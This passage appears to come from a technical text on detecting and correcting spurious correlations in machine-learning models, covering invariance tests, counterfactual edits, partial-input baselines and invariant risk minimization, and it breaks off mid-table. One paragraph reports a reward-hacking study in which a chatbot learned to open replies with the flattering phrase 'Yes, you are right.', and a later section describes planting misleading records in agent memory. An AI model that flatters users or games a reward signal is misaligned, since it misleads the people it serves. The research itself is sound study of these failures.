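If the classifier predicts star ratings and Z is genre, this gap is harmless. Fans of one genre rate more generously, so a classifier that was always right would have an even larger gap, 70% against 30%. But if the classifier predicts helpfulness votes and Z is sentiment, with product type as the confounder, the gap shows that the predictions respond to something that sentiment affects. The numbers are identical in both cases, so we need the graph to tell which interpretation is correct.

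Enforcing the wrong test harms the star-rating classifier, which would have to treat the two genres differently to label half the cases as positive at each value of Z. For example, at Z = 1 it could keep its 10% false-positive rate but detect only 67% of the positives. At Z = 0 it could still detect 90% of the positives but would mislabel 33% of the negatives.

### Training models to pass

Veitch and colleagues turned both tests into training penalties. Both penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions by comparing the averages of many functions of the predictions, not just the average prediction. The marginal penalty is the distance between the predictions at Z = 0 and those at Z = 1. The conditional penalty uses the same distance, computed separately within each label. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to minimize its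 usual error plus a multiple of one of the two penalties.

Their cleanest experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with four or five stars as the positive label. For each review, they flipped a coin to decide whether to add the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to every "and" and "the". They then resampled the reviews so that 30% of those with the first suffix and 70% of those with the second were positive. Because the suffix means nothing, swapping it produces an exact counterfactual, which is almost never possible with real attributes. The data are anticausal, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches this causal structure. Swapping the suffix changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. On anticausal reviews without the artificial suffixes, the marginal penalty increased the model's sensitivity to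 Z.

They also tested the penalties on MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources. Here too, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, and negation words signal contradiction. Z was the presence of a negation word. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst, but the marginal penalty did not. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will do badly on contradictions without negation words, which are common. According to Gururangan and colleagues, none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MultiNLI appears in more than 7.6% of its contradictions.

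Researchers have since applied the penalties to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the preferred reply began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected reply did the other 20%. They trained a chatbot with each version of the reward model and sampled 50 replies to every test prompt. Without a penalty, the phrase appeared in all 50 replies for 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

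The better result for the conditional penalty looks odd, because in their graph the text affects the preference label, which requires the marginal penalty. A likely explanation is that they inserted the phrase according to which reply was preferred. This means that the label affected the phrase in this dataset, and in that case the theorem requires the conditional test.

However, a model that depends less on Z is not necessarily better. In the same paper's experiment on film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias towards concepts such as music and comedy, but accuracy on reviews containing the concept fell from 72–76% without a penalty to 56–61%. The marginal penalty reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 86–89%.

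### Why passing is not enough

A counterfactually invariant predictor must pass the test that fits its graph, but a predictor can pass without being invariant. For example, an LLM judge might accept or reject one reply per question, with a coin flip determining whether the reply is long or short. If the judge accepts only long replies on half the questions and only short replies on the other half, it accepts 50% of replies at each length, so its verdicts are independent of length. Yet every verdict would have changed if the reply had been the other length. A judge that ignored length and accepted the replies to half the questions would have the same acceptance rates.

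Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences limits how often changing Z would change a yes-or-no prediction. The rates of yes predictions at each value of Z can limit it. If the judge accepted only 10% of replies at each length, at most 20% of its verdicts could depend on length, with 10% of replies accepted only when long and another 10% accepted only when short.

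Their second result is that, in almost all models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. A predictor that uses something Z affects can be invariant only if Z's effects cancel exactly. If Z affects every part of the input, only a predictor that gives the same answer for every input is invariant. This is a serious difficulty for attributes as pervasive as style.

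A pass is therefore weak evidence. It means that the analyst looked for one trace of dependence on Z and did not find it. Repeating the test within topics or question types makes a pass stronger evidence, because effects that cancel overall may not cancel within a group. For the imaginary judge, splitting the questions into mathematics and chat might reveal the problem.

A clear failure is more informative. If the graph is right and the gap is too large to be chance, the predictor is not invariant, though its dependence on Z may still be harmless. Veitch and colleagues give an anticausal example in which the input is 1 only when both the label and Z are 1. The only invariant predictor ignores the input, even though an input of 1 always means the label is 1, however common each value of Z is.

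These tests also need a label or score. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that open-ended replies have neither. They instead compared replies to matched prompts that differed only in race or gender, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of replies but widened the differences between groups.

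### Testing predictions for a known confounder

Medical researchers separately developed the conditional test to check whether a model has picked up a confounder they had measured. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, Chaibub Neto (2018) used restricted shuffles of the data to test whether an algorithm had learned signs of disease or signs of the confounder. This method requires refitting the model, which can take a lot of computation.

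Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, introduced the partial confounder test, which needs only the labels, the predictions and the confounder. Its null hypothesis is that the prediction is independent of the confounder given the label, the condition Veitch and colleagues derive for anticausal data. A simple correlation between prediction and confounder would be misleading. For example, if the label correlates with age, the predictions will too, even if the model doesn't use age.

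The procedure first estimates how the confounder depends on the label. It then shuffles the confounder many times, favouring arrangements that fit this estimate. Each shuffled copy keeps the confounder's relation to the label but loses any further connection with the predictions. The procedure then computes R², the share of the variation in one variable that another accounts for, between the predictions and the real confounder and between the predictions and each copy. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as high as the real confounder's.

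The test makes no assumption about the distribution of a model's predictions, which is often irregular, but it does assume that the estimated relation between confounder and label is roughly correct. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by a theorem of Shah and Peters that Spisak cites, no test of conditional independence can both control false alarms and have useful power for every possible distribution. Continuous labels are harder to handle because few cases share exactly the same value. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a measure of conditional dependence suited to training models with such labels.

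An earlier version of Spisak's paper, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021), applies the test to models that predict an autism diagnosis from brain scans. Moving in the scanner distorts the images, and movement was associated with the diagnosis. Spisak compared an uncorrected model with models corrected in two common ways. One regresses movement out of each brain feature, and the other, COMBAT, was designed to remove differences between batches of data.

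| Correction for movement | R², prediction and movement | R², prediction and diagnosis | p-value of the partial confounder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.126 | < 0.0001 |
| Regression | 0.359 | 0.020 | < 0.0001 |
| COMBAT | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.59 |

Regression made the confounding worse and removed most of the model's ability to predict the diagnosis. COMBAT worked for movement. But when Spisak applied each method to differences between imaging centres, the test still detected confounding (p = 0.04 after regression and 0.009 after COMBAT). Researchers who assumed that their correction had worked would have missed the remaining confounding.

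A high p-value in a small sample means little. In Spisak's simulations, the test detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions 94–100% of the time with 1,000 cases, but only 7–44% with 50. A low p-value can also mislead if the label is inaccurate. Suppose one hospital records pneumonia more readily than another, as Mount Sinai did in the X-ray data. A smaller share of its patients with a positive label will truly have pneumonia. Even a model that detects the disease perfectly would then fail the test, because its predictions for patients with the same label would differ between the two hospitals.

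The companion full confounder test checks whether prediction and label are independent given the confounder. Rejecting independence means that the model has learned something beyond the confounder. For the autism model corrected by regression, the test did not reject independence (p = 0.1).

A simpler check is to see how well the suspected confounders predict the label on their own. Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of 28,088 people in the UK Biobank. They used models to predict seven sleep traits, including insomnia and snoring, from 4,677 measurements of each brain. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.59. Models given only demographic variables such as age and sex did about as well, so the 0.59 is poor evidence that brain images contain information about sleep.

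### Models that see only part of the input

The comparison with age and sex is a negative control, which repeats the procedure without the component that is supposed to make it work. If the result hardly changes, that component probably wasn't responsible for it. Language researchers use an equivalent called a partial-input baseline. They train a new model on inputs with an essential part missing and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

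Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which did not see the premise, was one such baseline. It reached 53.9% accuracy on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also from 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a neural version on ten inference datasets, six of which appear here.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
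|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced pronouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On six of the ten datasets, the baseline was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest proportional gains were on the two for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, as the graph with an arrow from label to hypothesis would suggest. But how a dataset was built does not explain every result. On SPR, the baseline beat the best published result for systems that saw both sentences, although no worker had written the hypotheses. Accuracy also has to be compared with the frequency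 of the most common label. On another of the datasets, the baseline's accuracy was 85.3%, but 85.3% of the examples had the same label.

A high score from a partial-input model shows that the hypothesis and label are connected by a path that does not depend on the premise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, notes that the score does not show which words carry the connection. The connection is also not necessarily an artefact. Poliak and colleagues accept that some of it could be general knowledge, since certain statements are unlikely to be true whatever the premise.

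A low score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of spurious correlations. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately broken version of SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. With other code words in the premise, the same three hypothesis words correspond to different labels. Either code word alone is compatible with every label, so a model that relies on the code words can do no better than chance if it sees only one sentence. A model that sees both sentences can label every example correctly without understanding any of the text.

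Feng and colleagues then found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered contradiction, apparently because the children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling. That answer is arguably a reasonable guess about photographs rather than an inference from the premise.

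### From a clue in the data to a model that uses it

A model that sees the whole input may be solving the task properly even when a partial-input baseline succeeds. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats the baseline's success and the full model's behavior as separate questions, and uses altered inputs to answer the second. A recent study of AI agents shows that the two answers can differ widely.

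*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error at a known step, and the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at that step in all but one run. A rule that picks the last step with written reasoning, without reading the text, is therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%.

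Those two judges barely used the clue. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the judges' accuracy fell by at most 9 points. Smaller models they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored nearly 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points on the edited ones. Every judge had the same clue, but training on the labels taught the smaller models to depend on it.

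Analysts can partly test the graph's predictions without editing any examples by scoring a model on those that the partial-input baseline gets wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell from 72–77% overall to 56–64% on these examples. Xu and Gao call this measure residual accuracy. On a second benchmark, with 163 failed runs, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that saw one turn at a time each identified the correct turn in 82 runs, but both were correct on only 36. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, so it could not have been relying only on the same clues.

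The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on errors that researchers had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%) but worse on errors that agents had made themselves (20.0% against 54.5%). The two tied overall only because the benchmark contained about two inserted errors for every natural one.

Negative controls can also expose a lenient scoring rule. In a third benchmark, the task is to identify which agents in a group were at fault, and partly correct answers get partial credit through a measure called micro-F1. A control that blames every agent scores 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only the exact set of agents at fault counts as correct, the control scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

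When a control succeeds, the next task is to find out how the clue got into the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position, across five benchmarks. In τ-bench, one of the five, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the other failures, the "faulty" step is labeled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step is nearly always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed step, the position rules performed near chance.

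## Editing inputs to see whether a feature changes the prediction

An analyst can edit an input to add or remove a suspect feature and run the model on both versions. If the edit changes nothing else, the difference between the two outputs measures the feature's effect, so the analyst doesn't have to infer it from existing data.

### Estimating an effect from edited pairs

The average causal effect has the same form as before, with the model's output f(x) as the outcome, such as the probability it gives to "contradiction". If X(1) is an input with the feature and X(0) the same input without it, the effect is

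E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))],

and the estimate from a set of edited pairs is the mean of their differences.

Here are five invented pairs for the premise "A man is asleep on a bench outside a closed shop." Each pair gives one sentence with and without "not".

| With "not" | Without "not" | Correct label | P(contradiction) with | P(contradiction) without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is not awake. | The man is asleep. | Entailment | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
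| The shop is not closed. | The shop is open. | Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| The shop is not open. | The shop is closed. | Entailment | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The man is not married. | The man is single. | Neutral | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The bench is not empty. | The bench is occupied. | Entailment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The mean difference is 0.20. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.154, so the standard error is 0.154/√5 = 0.069 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39. Treating the ten probabilities as two unrelated groups would give the same estimate but a larger standard error of 0.148, because it would count the variation between sentences as noise.

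The result also depends on which texts the analyst starts from. Removing a feature from texts that have it can have a different average effect from adding it to texts that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) recommends deciding which effect is relevant before estimating anything.

### Effects on the model and on the correct label

The effect of "not" in this table is spurious because the correct label is the same in both versions. If the edit had instead turned "The man is not asleep" into "The man is asleep", the correct label would have changed from contradiction to entailment, so the model's answer should have changed too. An edit therefore shows a spurious dependence only when the change in the model's output doesn't match the change in the correct label.

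In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that the sentiment label reversed, while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" stayed, so a model relying on them would tend to make the same prediction as before. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.2%.

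They also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI. In one version of the task, workers kept the hypothesis and wrote two new premises, one for each of the other labels. A classifier given only the hypothesis must predict the same label for all three pairs. If it was right about the original pair, it will be wrong about both new ones, and if it was wrong about the original, it will be right about exactly one of them. A hypothesis-only classifier with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI should therefore score about (1 − 0.69)/2 = 15.5% on the new pairs. The measured accuracy was 15.4%.

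BERT was given both sentences, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4% to 54.3% on pairs with edited premises. Some of the drop may be because these pairs are harder. A version of BERT trained on such pairs scored only 66.3% on them, although it had far less training data.

Arithmetic problems allow both kinds of edit without human writers, because a program can calculate the new answer. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) start from problems such as "Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. How many does he have?" The model's answer should change to match the new sum if the numbers become 20 and 13, but stay the same if they become 11 and 14, which still add up to 25.

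In causal terms, the correct answer is a mediator between the numbers and the model's answer. Editing the numbers and letting the correct answer change measures their total effect on the model's answer. Editing them while keeping the correct answer fixed measures their controlled direct effect. In a good model, the total effect is large and the direct effect is small. Stolfo and colleagues applied the same approach to wording by replacing the story with another that required the same operation.

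One study tested models on 500 edited pairs generated from each of 437 templates for problems with two numbers and 307 for problems with three. For most of the smaller models, edits that preserved the correct answer changed the prediction almost as often as edits that altered that answer. Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, did much better on two-number problems, where its prediction changed after 17% of the answer-preserving edits. On three-number problems, its prediction changed after 87% of them.

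A model that guesses will change its answer after most edits, whether or not the correct answer has changed, so the 87% does not necessarily mean that Davinci-003 had learned spurious associations with particular numbers. The direct effect is therefore informative only when compared with the total effect, and the gap between the two was much smaller for three-number problems.

### Why rewriting twice can help

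Changing an attribute such as sentiment or complexity usually means rewriting the text. Language models can do this cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change nothing except the chosen attribute.

To measure the error caused by unintended edits, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also removed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos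 did not return and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

Suppose the reward is g(W) + h(S), where W is the attribute of interest and S stands for features that rewriting may change by accident. Let S₀, S₁ and S₂ be the values of those features in the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. For a text that starts with W = 1, the two comparisons are

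- original and first rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(S₀) − h(S₁)
- second rewrite and first rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(S₂) − h(S₁).

If the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions, h(S₂) and h(S₁) have the same average, so the error cancels. RATE averages the second comparison over many texts, reversing the order for texts that start with W = 0.

This argument assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption would fail if a rewriter added headings whenever it lengthened a reply and removed them whenever it shortened one. The estimated effect of length would then include the effect of headings.

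As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words in the typo experiment, the RATE estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further away. They then tested several leading reward models and found that comparing the average scores of long and short replies in existing datasets gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. They conclude that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This explanation does not apply to the length bias of the AlpacaEval judge, because Dubois and colleagues had changed the prompt rather than compared unrelated replies.

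### Finding suspects automatically and testing them

All these studies began with a feature that someone already suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for features as well as the test. They gave GPT-4o unlabelled examples from MultiNLI, and it proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. After removing duplicates and faulty code, they kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selected the top ten.

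To find out whether a model used these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava first checked that it overpredicted the associated label on examples where the pattern was present but that label was wrong. They then used GPT-4o to remove the pattern from examples without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the correct label was still the same. A pattern counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

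They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, training each model three times. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For the five patterns selected here, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
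|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

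BERT and RoBERTa differed most clearly on a pattern that combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. On the same 78 edited pairs, the pattern had a clear effect on BERT (p = 0.0025 in one run) and no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

The last row of the table is less convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as a strong correlation that neither model uses, but the drop of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the drop for negation words. This test had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. They calculated that it had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

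In a control experiment on film-review sentiment, words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 patterns that could be tested had a significant effect on BERT. This suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words. It may still have used other sentiment words, because the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still expressed it.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed for both models. Six of them included words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. But a moderation model should respond to insults, so the drop is evidence of a shortcut only if the edited comments were as toxic as before. A comment can become much milder and still be labelled "toxic". A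 human reviewer agreed that the label was unchanged in 49 of 50 edited comments, but that sample had only five comments for each pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to divide the training data into balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used groups labelled by hand. The 71.8% result used only the nine patterns that had also passed a stricter test, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others. With all ten patterns, accuracy was 70.7%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the stricter test added little to this repair.

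### Spurious records in an agent's memory

Many AI agents keep records of earlier tasks and retrieve them when making later decisions, so a misleading pattern in those records can affect an agent long after the task that produced it. *The Trap of Trajectory* builds a benchmark of such patterns, keeping a candidate only if two checks agree.

ALFWorld, for example, is a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks through text commands. Going to the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success, because both are common in tasks that involve cooling something. The first check is a conditional-independence test, in which conditioning on the type of task reduces the correlation to 0.03.

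The second check uses two sets of edited records. The association should disappear in the set where the type of task stays fixed and remain in the set where it varies. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a simulator of school science experiments), the researchers replayed the agent's actions with the relevant variable held fixed. For WebShop and LoCoMo (a collection of long conversations), they used a language model to rewrite the relevant passage. They rejected any rewrite that altered 15% or more of the surrounding text or that a second model flagged as inconsistent.

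These edits set the value of the suspected common cause rather than the suspicious feature. They test the proposed explanation for the correlation, which is less direct than making an agent go to the fridge first and seeing whether it succeeds more often. If the common cause wasn't recorded, the researchers have to use a measured proxy. For colliders, they compare the stored records with a sample that includes the records the memory system would have left out.

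Both checks also treat a non-significant association as evidence of no association, which is risky with little data. The WebShop graph came from 81 recorded shopping sessions, yet it supplied almost half of the benchmark's validated pairs.

The researchers then planted records of these patterns in four memory systems, each paired with three language models, and measured how often the agents' reasoning followed the patterns. These are the percentages for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld.

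| Memory system | Accuracy on the original tasks | Followed pattern: recorded confounder | Followed pattern: hidden confounder | Followed pattern: collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Memory made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks and much more likely to follow a planted pattern. The second difference is partly due to the design of the comparison, since an agent without memory never sees the planted records. Even so, the rates show that these systems often retrieved misleading records and that the model often relied on them.

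The paper's proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how a system stores and ranks its records. It represents each record as a list of numbers and subtracts the average of the records written at the same step to remove their shared context. When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL lowers the rank of those whose relevance seems to depend on differences between steps rather than on their own content. With Llama 4 and G-Memory on ALFWorld, it reduced reliance on hidden-confounder patterns from 57.6% to 38.3% and raised ordinary accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%.

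### When edits mislead

Edits often change more than one feature. When several of UNMASK's patterns occurred in the same sentence pair, GPT-4o tried to remove them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each measured effect as an upper limit on what that pattern contributes. Three of their ten patterns measure word overlap in slightly different ways, so adding their effects would count much of the same influence more than once.

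Edited text can also be recognisably different from ordinary text. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model's output may therefore change partly because of odd phrasing. Editors also differ in which parts of a text they change. When two workers reversed the sentiment of the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by less in longer reviews.

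Finally, an edit can test only a feature that a person or program has proposed. UNMASK can't find a shortcut that its code can't express, such as a topic or a writing style. On one part of RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies, none of UNMASK's 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether that part has no surface clues or has a kind their method misses.

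### Training on edited examples

Edited pairs can expose a spurious dependence, and training on them, which is called counterfactual data augmentation, might remove it. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on 3,414 reviews, half original and half edited, with BERT trained on the same number of originals. The mixed set gave higher accuracy on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

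The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on MultiNLI. Adding edited pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding ordinary pairs. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

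RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' word counts support this, since "no" was among the ten words that workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. The workers who wrote SNLI's original hypotheses had the same habit, which biased the dataset.

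*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives a more general explanation. A text usually contains several genuine clues to its label, and a worker making a minimal edit may change only one or two. If workers reverse a review's sentiment by replacing adjectives, a sentence about walking out of the cinema may appear unchanged under both labels. A model trained on those pairs would learn to ignore the sentence, even though it is good evidence of a negative opinion.

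One response is to allow larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. This answers the objection for sentiment but not for inference, where Huang and colleagues found no advantage in training on edited examples. They still recommend edited examples for testing models, and suggest that experts could guide crowdworkers towards edits that target a particular shortcut.

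## Comparing several datasets or environments

Comparing data from several sources, unlike editing examples, can expose an unreliable feature before anyone suspects it. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital or website, within which the data follow one distribution. If a feature causes the label, its relation to the label should be the same in every environment, as long as the label is produced in the same way in each. A spurious relation often changes between environments because it depends on local facts, such as which patients a hospital treats.

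*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that must tell cows from camels. Cows might stand in green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A model trained on the combined pictures can learn that green means cow. The difference between 80% and 90% is a sign that the background is unreliable, but researchers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together before training.

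### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set of features has the same relation to the label in every environment. The label's direct causes form such a set if no environment acts on the label directly and no hidden variable confounds the relation. The analyst then

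1. chooses a set of features and predicts the label from it by regression in each environment
2. tests whether the coefficients and the size of the errors are the same everywhere, and rejects the set if they are not
3. repeats this for every possible set, including the empty one
4. keeps only the features that belong to all the accepted sets.

Suppose hours of study affect a student's exam mark, and the mark affects the student's satisfaction with the course. In suitable units, the mark equals hours plus noise, and satisfaction equals the mark plus noise, where each noise term has a variance of 1. Two schools differ only in the variance of study time between students, which is 1 in school A and 4 in school B.

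| Features used to predict the mark | Coefficients, A | Error variance, A | Coefficients, B | Error variance, B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | No |
| Hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | No |
| Hours and satisfaction | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Only hours belongs to both accepted sets, so the procedure returns hours. An analyst who cared only about accuracy would also have kept satisfaction, because it halves the error variance. If a third school had a noisier satisfaction survey, with a noise variance of 4, the best coefficients there would be 0.8 for hours and 0.2 for satisfaction, and the test would reject the set containing both variables.

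With tests at the 5% level, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of returning no false causes. It can return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes. But it may miss real causes, and it often returns nothing. With only one environment, there is no other environment in which the empty set's relation to the label could differ, so the procedure should return nothing. Adding environments can increase, but never reduce, the number of causes that are identifiable in principle.

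The analyst doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, which helps when a benchmark is assembled from many websites. The environment works somewhat like an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Mount Sinai's looser labelling standard would violate this requirement. An analyst can also split a single dataset into environments, but only by something the label does not affect. Splitting the students by satisfaction could change the relation between hours and marks.

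The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. The procedure also requires features that could plausibly cause what the analyst wants to predict, which excludes single pixels in a photograph.

### Invariant risk minimization and the coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for inputs such as images, where a neural network has to construct its own features. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to

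minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment.

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. This is hard to solve, because checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version therefore lets Φ make the whole prediction and treats w as a single number that multiplies it:

minimize Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1]² }.

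If making the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its method, IRM, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Digits 0 to 4 received one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and then 25% of the labels were flipped. Each image was then given the colour that matched its final label, except for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment, which received the other colour.

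| How often the clue matches the label | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
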